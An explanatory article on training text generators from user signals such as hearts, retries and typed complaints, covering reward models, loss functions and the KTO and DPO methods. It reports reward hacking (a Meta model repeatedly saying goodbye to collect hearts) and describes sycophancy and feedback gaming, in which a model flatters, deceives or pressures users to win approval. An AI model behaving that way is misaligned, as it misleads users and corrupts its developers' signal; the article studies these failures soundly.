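# Training generative models on user feedback: engagement, diversity and manipulation

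## What it means to train a generator on user feedback

Generative models produce text, images, music or video in answer to a prompt. Developers first train a model to imitate a very large body of existing material, then train it further towards outputs that people judge to be good. The standard method relies on paid annotators for these judgements. Training on user feedback uses the product's own users instead. The company records what people do after they see an output (tap a heart, click, send another message, come back the next day), treats these actions as judgements, and trains the model to produce more of whatever drew favourable ones. Each recorded action is called a *user signal*.

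### One bedtime story

Suppose a parent types "Tell me a bedtime story for a five-year-old" into a chat assistant. The model behind the assistant assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the software draws one of them, a word or a piece of a word at a time. If the software drew four answers, the first might be about a rabbit who loses a mitten, finds it and falls asleep. In the second, a lighthouse keeper's daughter might learn to talk to the fog. The third might be a dragon story that stops just as the cave door opens and offers the next chapter. The fourth might be the rabbit story again, but with an opening line telling the parent that only a wonderful mother or father would think to ask.

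Researchers call the model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The word comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from a score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains how the field's terms apply to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next word fragment, and the *reward* is a number for how good the action was. When the reward is for a whole answer, it is assigned to the last fragment, and every earlier fragment gets zero. So if the dragon story gets a heart, the training procedure can't tell from the reward whether the parent liked the dragon, liked the cliffhanger or was in a good mood.

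Hearts are too rare for a developer to train the model by updating it slightly after each one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chat assistant put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training also requires scores for many outputs that no user will ever see.

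Developers therefore train the policy with a second model, called a *reward model*, which predicts the judgement a person would give an output for a given prompt. The prediction serves as the reward. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives cost as one reason for using a reward model, since developers who have one need not keep asking people for judgements during training. It also notes that the approach assumes judging is easier to learn than writing, so a reward model should become reliable on less data than the policy would need. This is plausible for bedtime stories, but it is still an assumption.

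Training can now continue without the parent. The policy writes several stories for a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring stories more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The company then runs an *A/B test* to find out whether real people also prefer the stories that the reward model scores highly. It gives the updated model to some users, chosen at random, leaves the others with the old one, and compares what the two groups do. If hearts go up, the updated model may replace the old one. Users then react to its stories, and the next round can begin.

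A reward model learns from a limited set of outputs. As the policy changes, its text becomes less and less like those outputs, and the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues put it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the *reference model*, which is the model as it stood before this round of training. It is called the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) illustrates it with points on a plane. The starting model scatters its points over several clusters, and the reward increases towards the right. Without the penalty, the best policy would keep moving right, away from every cluster, but the penalty makes it shift right while still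 resembling the starting model. The developer chooses how heavy to make the penalty.

### Imitation and reward

When a model learns from examples instead, the developer supplies a good bedtime story and training makes that text more probable. Somebody has to write the story first, and the example cannot convey that the lighthouse story was better than the dragon story. Training on a reward requires only a judgment of what the model itself produced. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert attributes much of the method's success to the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

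The same reasoning applies to image and video generators. Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, point out that these generators usually learn to match their training data, but how closely they match it is often a poor guide to what looks right to a person. A reward can represent anything that somebody can score, even if nobody has a formula for it.

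Imitation has a fixed target, so a model that imitates human stories too well will at worst sound like a human story. A model trained on reward instead moves towards whatever scores well, whether or not anyone meant to reward it. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve what the reward was meant to represent. At Meta, Han and colleagues noticed that users often left a heart at the end of a conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version of the model they trained hardest on predicted hearts began saying goodbye turn after turn, in one case to a user who was typing gibberish.

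### Annotators and users

Paid annotators follow written instructions. Lambert says these are full of corner cases and priorities, and that the developer and a data vendor agree on them before work starts. The annotator typically sees two answers side by side and marks which is better, and by how much, on a five- or eight-point scale. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and runs in weekly batches for about six weeks. He thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used in a final model.

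The parent with the bedtime story has no instructions and usually sees a single answer. Some products fall in between. ChatGPT has sometimes shown people two answers and asked which they prefer, and Midjourney, an image generator, shows several pictures per prompt and, by Lambert's account, trains on the user's choice. Once the product exists, the parent's reaction costs the company almost nothing. But only some users bother to give feedback, and a company can't simply ask more often, because earlier work cited by Chang and colleagues suggests that frequent requests make users less satisfied.

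The case for still using user feedback is that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers. According to Chang and colleagues, those guidelines start from what researchers assume people want, based on past experience and a limited number of interviews. Han and colleagues call the result "proxy preferences defined by researchers". Both groups are arguing for a replacement, which is a reason to discount their criticism somewhat, but it seems right as far as it goes, because annotators don't have the need that led the user to make the request.

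The parent's reaction is harder to interpret, because some of it concerns only that parent. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) examines complaints and corrections that users typed in real English-language chats. One user asked for a pasta recipe and then said that it should be vegan, which is useful to know about the user but isn't a fault in the recipe. A language model sorted the cases and judged that 47.9% of them contained something that should apply to everyone asking the same question, so by this count about half of what users object to is a personal wish. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's judgments and agreed with 86.1% of them.

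Researchers disagree about how useful typed complaints are as training material. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of such complaints improved a model's answers to short, purpose-written questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute the weak results to how others score them. In their experiments, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of real cases with the user's complaint and 70% without it, yet an automated judge comparing the two revisions often picked the wrong one. Their own figures for real chats are uncertain because they also come from an automated judge, which agreed only weakly with human checkers on those chats (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

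Users also often miss things that a guideline would tell an annotator to look for. The reward model that Han and colleagues built from users' heart reactions could barely separate factual from non-factual answers, and it sometimes gave proper refusals lower scores, because few people put a heart on a refusal.

### What users want

"What users want" can mean at least four things, and a company that trains on feedback has to pick one, knowingly or not.

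When the parent taps the heart on the dragon story that stops at the cave door, that is *approval* of one answer. The child demands chapter after chapter, and the family is back the following night. That is *engagement*, which covers how many people use a product, how often and how much. At a quarter to ten the parent wishes they had got the rabbit story, so *satisfaction on reflection* is low. The child is tired at school the next day, which counts against the story's *benefit* whether or not the parent connects the two. The company's logs include the heart and the extra chapters, but the company learns of the parent's regret only if the parent complains, and it has no record of the child's tiredness.

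Something like this happens in real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is a study led from Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant. It used Claude models to search 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Some users had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, then came back regretting it and saying things like "it wasn't me". Such cases were rare. Regretted or otherwise distorted actions appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and false beliefs that users had visibly adopted appeared in 0.048%.

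In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for distortion received thumbs-up at an above-average rate. The rate was well below average when users had already acted against their own values, which they often regretted, but it stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, and most of those users went on believing it. Reflection lowered approval in the first case but not in the second, so even a company that could measure considered satisfaction would miss some harm. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that each rating covers a whole conversation and that nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more restrained reply.

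Training a model for approval can also have different effects from training it for engagement. Han and colleagues report that Meta's models trained on heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without that training, because users tend to give hearts around farewells. Rewarding the models when users sent another message would presumably have had the opposite effect.

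The same issues arise with feedback from annotators. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) lists, among the presumptions of the annotator-based method, that choices between pairs of answers can serve as a basis for human values. Training on heart reactions makes a similar assumption about users who didn't know they were giving feedback.

### Which diversity

*Output diversity* is how much a model's outputs differ in meaning. A story about a rabbit who loses a mitten and one about a hedgehog who loses a scarf share few nouns but have the same plot. "Diversity" can also refer to comparisons at several levels, and a finding about one level may not hold for the others.

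- Among answers to one prompt: the parent asks for another story ten times and gets ten plots, or one plot ten times.
- Across prompts: the bedtime story, a wedding toast and a cover letter differ in content, but may all come in the same cheerful voice with the same tidy ending.
- Across users: a thousand parents ask on the same evening, and their children hear a thousand stories or one.
- Across companies: a parent who is tired of the rabbit switches to a rival's assistant and meets the rabbit there.

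A model that varies its answers to one prompt will also vary them across users, since each user gets a separate sample. But answers can vary across users without varying for any one user. For example, an assistant that learned each family's favourite story could tell that story every night, even if no two families heard the same one. Variety within each company's model also doesn't guarantee any difference between companies, because two models can spread their answers widely over the same range of plots.

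### Where the practice came from

Search engines and recommender systems have learned from users' behaviour for decades. Chang and colleagues cite research from 1998 and 2002 on using signals such as clicks to decide what to show people. Chat assistants were slow to adopt this approach, partly because a conversation gives users little to click on.

The other line is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which supplied the reward model. Researchers first showed that a system could learn a reward from people's comparisons instead of a hand-written formula, then applied the idea to language. Liang and colleagues single out InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which followed instructions better than the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Developers now also use training data that AI systems write to their specification,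 but Sharma and colleagues still describe the role of human feedback as central.

The important difference between a generator trained on user feedback and a recommender is that the generator writes the items itself and can keep adjusting them to the reward for as long as training lasts. A recommender can only choose from a catalogue that other people made. If clicks favour flattering or lurid items, it can promote the most flattering or lurid ones in the catalogue, but it can't create more extreme ones.

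Two risks follow. The first is that outputs become narrower. Suppose the average parent scores the rabbit story slightly higher than the lighthouse story. A policy that maximised the score with no KL penalty would then always tell the rabbit story, even though plenty of families liked the lighthouse nearly as well. This concentration on a few types of output, when others are equally good, is called *mode collapse*. The second risk is that outputs become manipulative. The fourth story in the example is the first one plus a compliment, and if the compliment brings in more hearts, training will favour it. Agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests is called *sycophancy*. It is a form of *feedback gaming*, which is reward hacking that works by influencing the person who gives the feedback. Feedback gaming also includes deception and pressure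 on people who are easily swayed.

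## From user reactions to a reward

A company that wants to train on its users' behaviour starts with a log of events, such as a user tapping a heart, asking for another version of a story, or closing the app. Before training a reward model on this log, the company has to decide which events count as favourable judgements, which answer each event refers to, and how to treat answers that drew no reaction.

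### What a product can record

Users show what they think of an answer through explicit feedback (a heart, a thumb, a star rating or a written comment), through what they do next, and through what they say in their next message. These signals differ in how common they are, how soon they arrive and how many things besides the user's opinion of the answer could explain them. Some figures below come from Chai, an app for chatting with invented characters, where Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran the experiments in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Others come from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat by type.

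| Signal | How common | Delay | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart or thumb | Hearts on about 0.1% of messages at Meta | Seconds | Thanks, a goodbye, a good mood |
| Star rating on request | Chai asks on 5% of responses | Seconds | Politeness |
| Written comment | Presumably rarer than a tap, as it takes more effort | Minutes | A wish peculiar to one user |
| Regenerating the answer | Possible on any answer | Seconds | Curiosity about the alternatives |
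| Clicking or copying | Depends on the kind of answer | Seconds to minutes | Interest without approval |
| Sending another message | About six in ten answers in WildChat | Seconds to minutes | Enjoyment, or an unfinished task |
| Returning the next day or month | One value per user, not per answer | A day to a month | Habit, or a new need |
| What the next message says | Renewed attempts with feedback are 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, praise 1.25% | Seconds to minutes | A change of mind |

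Explicit judgements are the easiest feedback to interpret, but they still need careful reading. On Chai, 84.3% of ratings were four stars out of four and 1.6% were one star. This may be because users were very happy with the conversations, or because bored users didn't leave ratings.

Behaviour is far more plentiful, but the same act can have opposite meanings in different products. Irvine and colleagues assume that people who send another message found the previous reply engaging, which is reasonable for an app that people open for fun. In WildChat, where many people want a task done, 83% of user messages after the fifth turn tried the same request again with feedback on what was missing. Jin and colleagues suggest that praise is rare because satisfied users often just leave. Rewarding an assistant when users continue the conversation would therefore partly reward answers that fail to finish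 the job.

Copying has a similar problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* that people copy good factual answers into their notes but rarely copy anything from open-ended chat, even when they enjoy it.

Whether users return to the product is the signal closest to what a company usually wants, but it is also the hardest to use. To measure thirty-day retention, the company has to keep the same people assigned to the same chatbot for thirty days. It then knows whether each user returned, but not which of the hundreds of messages they may have read mattered.

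The user's next message carries the most information, but a company has to find the feedback in it. When Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations turn by turn, they found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Their broad categories include rephrasing a request and asking for clarification, which partly explains why their share is so much higher than the one in the table. With a prompt they had improved, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had marked in their two datasets, and 61% of what it flagged was correct.

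Using praise as a reward requires particular caution. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. When they read these requests, they saw that users tended to praise the model for complying when it should have refused.

### Two ways to score a prediction

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its *loss*, a number for how wrong its predictions are. If the question is whether a signal occurred, the standard choice is *binary cross-entropy*:

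L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

Here N is the number of answers in the training data, and Σ sums over them, indexed by i. The label yᵢ is 1 if the signal followed answer i and 0 if it didn't. The reward model uses the prompt and the answer to compute pᵢ, the predicted probability of the signal, and ln is the natural logarithm. For each answer, one of the two terms is multiplied by zero, so only the other counts. If the parent hearted the dragon story and the model had predicted 0.5, the story adds 0.69 to the sum. A prediction of 0.01 would have added 4.6. The average loss is lowest when the predictions match the real frequencies.

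If users choose between two answers to the same prompt, developers normally use the *Bradley-Terry loss*, named after two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952:

L = −(1/M) Σⱼ ln σ( r(xⱼ, aⱼ) − r(xⱼ, bⱼ) )

M is the number of pairs, indexed by j. In pair j, xⱼ is the prompt, aⱼ is the answer the user chose and bⱼ is the one the user rejected. The reward model's score r can be any real number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the gap between two scores into a probability that the user picks the first answer. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

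The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two stories' scores. Adding five to every story's score would leave the loss unchanged, so a developer can't tell from the scores whether either story was any good. A cross-entropy score has an absolute meaning because it estimates how often the signal occurs, but it also reflects anything else that makes the signal likely. If parents give more hearts at bedtime, even dull bedtime stories score well. Comparing stories written for the same prompt cancels such effects.

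Most users see a single answer, though, so a company that wants pairs usually has to construct them. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) avoids pairs by using ordinal regression, which predicts a position on an ordered scale. The researchers extracted 186,000 pieces of feedback from WildChat and report that the resulting reward model matched or beat conventional ones and improved as more users contributed.

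### When the signal is rare

Suppose users hearted 1,000 of the million answers in a log, or 0.1%. If a reward model is trained in batches of 256 answers, fewer than one batch in four would contain a hearted answer. A model that predicted a 0.001 probability of a heart for every answer, regardless of the text, would already have a very low loss.

Developers can respond by *upsampling*, or raising the share of rare cases in the training data. They can either repeat the hearted answers or discard most of the others, and both methods change the proportions in the same way. If they keep all 1,000 hearted answers and a random 9,000 of the rest, hearted answers make up 10% of the data, and each remaining answer without a heart represents 111 in the log.

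The trained model gives the lighthouse story a score of 0.5 because half of the similar answers in the training data had hearts. Suppose ten had hearts and ten did not. The ten without hearts represent 1,110 answers in the log, so the real frequency of hearts among similar answers is 10 in 1,120, or about 0.9%.

The general rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If π is the real share of hearts and π′ the share after upsampling, then

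real odds = score odds × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π′ / (1 − π′)]

With π = 0.001 and π′ = 0.1, the correction divides the odds by 111. A score of 0.1 becomes 0.001, the average rate in the log, and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.075.

None of this changes which of two stories scores higher, so a system that writes several stories and keeps the highest-scoring one will make the same choice either way. It does matter when the size of the score is used, not just the ranking. A policy trained on the raw scores would treat a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 as equal to one from 0.5 to 0.9, but the first adds 0.8 percentage points to the real chance of a heart and the second adds 6.6. Developers who want to add the heart score to another reward, or to forecast how many hearts an A/B test will bring, need to decide which scale to use.

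### Silence, and who breaks it

Upsampling makes hearts less scarce in the data, but every answer without one is still labeled 0. That label is correct for predicting whether an answer gets a heart, but wrong if the developer uses the prediction to measure whether people liked the answer. A parent who put the phone down because the child fell asleep during the lighthouse story looks the same in the log as a parent who hated the story.

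The people who do react are also a selected group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 parents ever tap the heart, and 15 of those 20 love a cliffhanger, while most of the other 980 want the child asleep by nine. A reward model trained on hearts learns the taste of the 20, and another year of hearts from the same people only makes its estimate of that taste more precise. The real evidence that users who react differ from those who don't is indirect. Few users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and praise is linked to inappropriate requests, so large differences are possible.

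Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu, propose a method called ImplicitRM to handle both missing negatives and uneven reactions. Taking copying as their example, they assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are in a situation where they would act on it. This gives four groups of answers: liked and copied, liked but not copied, disliked by someone who would have copied a better answer, and disliked by someone who wouldn't have copied any answer.

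Two small networks, built on top of a language model, read the prompt and the answer. One estimates p, the probability that the user likes the answer. The other estimates t, the probability that the user is disposed to act. If nothing was copied, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The numerator is the probability that the user likes the answer and stays silent, and the denominator is the probability of silence for any reason. Suppose p = 0.6. In open chat, where few people copy anything, t might be 0.2, and silence lowers the probability that the user liked the answer only slightly, from 60% to 55%. For a factual question with t = 0.9, silence lowers it to 13%.

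ImplicitRM replaces the label 0 with this fraction in the cross-entropy loss. It trains the second network the same way, using the estimated chance that the user was disposed to act, then recomputes the fractions and repeats.

The method rests on three strong assumptions. Users copy an answer only when they approve of it, never by accident. For a given prompt and answer, the disposition to act is independent of whether the user likes the answer. And t depends on the text but not on the person, so the method cannot correct for the 20 parents who give all the hearts.

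Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from users' true preferences. The proof requires the estimated group probabilities to be correct, which is a strong assumption because the log contains information only about the product of p and t. An answer that half of users like and a fifth would act on produces as many copies as one that a fifth like and half would act on, so separating the two cases requires information from outside the log.

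The tests used three public datasets of answers rated by people or an AI model, rather than real logs. The team reduced the ratings to liked or not liked and hid some of the positive labels to imitate users who stay silent. They then measured R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions accounted for.

| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
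|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Treating silence as dislike clearly does badly. Older methods that allow for hidden positives already achieved most of the improvement, and ImplicitRM adds 0.03 to 0.05. Its advantage over treating silence as dislike was largest when few liked answers drew a visible signal. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of liked answers drew one and 0.10 when 90% did.

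Hearts from real users are much rarer than that. If users like half of the answers they get, hearts on 0.1% of messages mean that only 0.2% of liked answers receive one. The simulation also tied the chance that a user acts to the answer's rating, not to the kind of conversation, although the difference between factual questions and open chat motivates the method. ImplicitRM states the problem well, but it is still unclear whether the method solves it on a live product.

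### What Chai's users came back for

Chai's experiment is old for this field, and its chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, further trained on novels. It is still useful because Irvine and colleagues trained reward models on different user signals and compared how each reward model affected real users over a month.

The labels came from 50 million partial conversations. For the continuation signal, the last message or last few messages of each conversation got the label 0, and all earlier ones got 1. This treats the end of a conversation as a sign of dislike, even when the user left for an unrelated reason. For the retry signal, a message got 0 if the user asked for a new version and 1 otherwise. A third reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation without asking for a new version.

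The reward models were small versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies, four in the standard set-up, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own parameters stayed the same. Each version went to a separate group of new users for thirty days. The changes are relative to a control group that got the chatbot with no reward model.

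| Reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

Of the three reward models, the one that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention. The one that favored replies users wouldn't retry hardly lengthened conversations, but its effect on retention was twice as large.

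One explanation is that people forgive an ordinary reply but remember a bad one. Chai's test of star ratings fits this. Reward models trained to predict at least two or at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 9%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. But 84% of ratings were four stars, so the four-star model may also have had trouble telling good replies from ordinary ones.

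More training data helped more than a bigger reward model, which favours companies with many users. Ten times as many training examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while ten times as many parameters added about 5.

The company ran all of this on its own app and published only relative changes, so outsiders can't tell whether a 30% improvement in retention represents many people or few. The preprint also has placeholders for some of the numbers.

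### Learning from what users write back

A developer can infer from a retry that something was wrong, but a typed reply often explains what. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the explanation helps. They had Gemini 3 Flash plant an error in good answers to hard questions, then asked the same model and a much smaller one, Qwen3-8B, to repair the answers with varying amounts of help. Gemini fixed 86% with no feedback, 90% when told only that there was a problem, 93% when told what the problem was, and 96% when told how to fix it. Qwen3-8B fixed 49%, 60%, 66% and 81%. Even a bare complaint helped, but specific feedback helped more, especially for the weaker model. The experiment tested only revision, not training, and the feedback was more reliable than a real user's would be because the model that planted the error also wrote the feedback.

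Jin and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University turned real replies into training data in two ways. The first starts from messages in which a user tries again and gives feedback. Suppose a user gets a plan for drawing every day and replies that it needs some numbers. The model revises the plan accordingly, and the two versions become a pair in which the revision is the preferred answer. Training then makes the revision more probable relative to the original. The loss has the Bradley-Terry form, but an answer's score is now how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference model does, so this step needs no separate reward model.

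The second method is for requests that drew no useful reply. A language model first uses all of a user's past messages to summarise, in up to five points, how the user likes to be answered. The policy then writes 64 answers to a request, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores them based on this summary, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair. Both methods also include the summary in the prompt during training. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% short ones.

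The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They didn't want it to learn from ChatGPT's text, so they replaced ChatGPT's answers in WildChat with ones Llama wrote to fit around the users' messages. The users' complaints were therefore about answers no longer in the data, which must have added some noise.

The main test used the last five conversations of each of 100 users, which had been set aside for it. OpenAI's o3 model played the user and chose between Llama's answer and the one ChatGPT had originally given. Llama won 32.5% of these comparisons before training, 52.0% after training on user-guided revisions, and 51.3% after training with the second method. Ten recruited people each judged 50 answers and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases.

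Much of this gain had little to do with what users complained about. As a control, the team had the model answer the same prompts again without seeing the original answer or the complaint, then trained on those pairs. That version won 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points gained with user-guided revisions were available without reading the feedback, and about 6 came from using it. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test with no user history, the two versions scored almost the same (35.2% against 34.7%, after adjusting for length).

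The team also tried the first method on mathematics, with simulated users who pointed to the first wrong step but did not correct it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Liu and colleagues found that complaints didn't help on long and complex questions. In one comparison, a Mistral model trained on answers revised in light of WildChat complaints scored 31.8 on such questions, while one trained on answers written from scratch scored 51.7. A difference in training method could explain the conflict with Jin and colleagues' results. Liu and colleagues trained their models to imitate the revised answers, whereas Jin and colleagues trained on pairs, which worked better than imitation in Jin and colleagues' tests. Liu and colleagues also suggest that learning from complaints teaches a model to guess at users' unstated wishes, which may hurt performance when a request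 already spells everything out.

Filtering may matter even more. Jin and colleagues discarded every revision that Athene-RM-8B scored below the original, along with pairs that scored poorly on other measures of quality. In the test with simulated users, training on user-guided revisions gained 23.4 points with filtering but only 2.5 without any. The users' replies determined what the model tried to fix, but an existing reward model could exclude any of those fixes from the training data.

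## How the generator is updated

A reward model only scores outputs, such as a bedtime story. Several training methods use these scores, or the users' judgements directly, to update the generator's parameters, and most of them approach the same mathematical target.

### The objective and its solution

Take a single prompt. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to output y (π no longer stands for the share of hearts), π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it, and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the policy that maximises

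J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Both sums run over all possible outputs. The first is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence from the reference model, weighted by β, a positive number the developer chooses.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution in a few lines. The probabilities have to sum to 1, so add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant that enforces this. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) is zero:

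r(y) − β( ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every output, this rearranges to ln π(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well, because any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered results that control theorists already had in the 2000s.

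Suppose the assistant can tell only the four bedtime stories from the start, with the reference probabilities and rewards below. The last three columns show the best policy for three values of β.

| Story | Reference model | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 40% | 0.4 | 36.0% | 18.8% | 0.5% |
| Rabbit with a compliment | 10% | 0.4 | 9.0% | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| Lighthouse | 30% | 0.2 | 22.1% | 7.2% | 0.05% |
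| Dragon with a cliffhanger | 20% | 1.0 | 32.8% | 69.3% | 99.3% |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates probability on the story with the highest reward. The two rabbit stories have the same reward, so the plain one stays four times as likely as the other at every β. A story with probability zero under the reference model also has probability zero under the policy, because the policy's probability is a multiple of the reference model's.

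*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that developers can't compute π* directly because Z is a sum over every text the model could write, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation. Developers instead have to train the model to approximate π*.

### Rejection sampling

The simplest method is to have the policy write N outputs for a prompt, keep the one that the reward model scores highest, and train the policy to imitate it. This loss has no β, so the developer controls how far the policy moves by choosing N. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N for the KL divergence between the best-of-N output distribution and the original one. The divergence is 0.64 for four outputs and 5.9 for a thousand, so drawing more outputs soon adds little. Running another round on the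 updated model moves it further.

Rejection sampling needs prompts and a score that ranks outputs correctly. It suits rare signals such as hearts because upsampling them preserves the order of the scores. But it discards most of the reward model's output, because the policy trains only on the highest-scoring of the four stories. If all four are dull, the policy learns to imitate the least dull one, unless the developer also sets a minimum score.

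### KTO

The next two methods rely on rearranging the solution above:

r(y) = β ln[ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β ln Z

If a policy is optimal for some reward, a developer can recover that reward, up to a constant for each prompt, by comparing the policy's probabilities with the reference model's. The developer can therefore train the policy directly on the judgements, without a separate reward model.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, do this with outputs that carry a single label, good or bad. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. Let s = ln[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ], which is positive if training has made the output more probable. Let z be an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model, which serves as the reference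 point. The loss for one output is

- w_good [ 1 − σ( β(s − z) ) ] if the label is good,
- w_bad [ 1 − σ( β(z − s) ) ] if the label is bad.

The loss falls when good outputs rise above z and bad ones fall below it. If the policy raised the probability of a good story through a change that also shifted everything else, z would rise too and the loss would hardly improve, so the policy has to learn what is specific to the good story.

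KTO suits signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down, where users deliberately express both approval and disapproval, and judge one answer without seeing an alternative. The weights w_good and w_bad correct for uneven numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, so with ten bad examples for every good one, each good example counts 10 to 15 times as much as a bad one. They trained Llama-7B after discarding 90% of the good examples, and it still beat the same model trained on the full set of pairs, with GPT-4 as the judge. But if users heart only 0.1% of messages, treating the rest as bad would call for weights of 1,000 to 1,500, far outside anything the researchers tried, and most answers without a heart aren't bad.

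KTO also copes with some of the noise in user feedback. An example has almost no influence on the update when s is very far from z, so an accidental thumbs-up on an answer that is very unlikely under the policy does little damage. The same property could make training ignore a rare but correct judgement. When users disagree, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a KTO update with equal weights favours the answer that the majority likes, whereas the pairwise method described next can favour the minority's answer if the reference model was strongly biased towards it.

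### Online DPO

Suppose a user has chosen output a over output b for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the term β ln Z, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

L = −ln σ( β ln[ π(a) / π_ref(a) ] − β ln[ π(b) / π_ref(b) ] )

Readers can check the algebra against the table. At β = 0.3, the dragon story goes from 20% to 69.3%, a factor of 3.47, and the rabbit story goes from 40% to 18.8%, a factor of 0.47. The expression inside σ is 0.3 × (ln 3.47 − ln 0.47) = 0.6, which equals the difference between the two stories' rewards, 1.0 and 0.4.

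Each update raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The update is larger when the policy's implied rewards put the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

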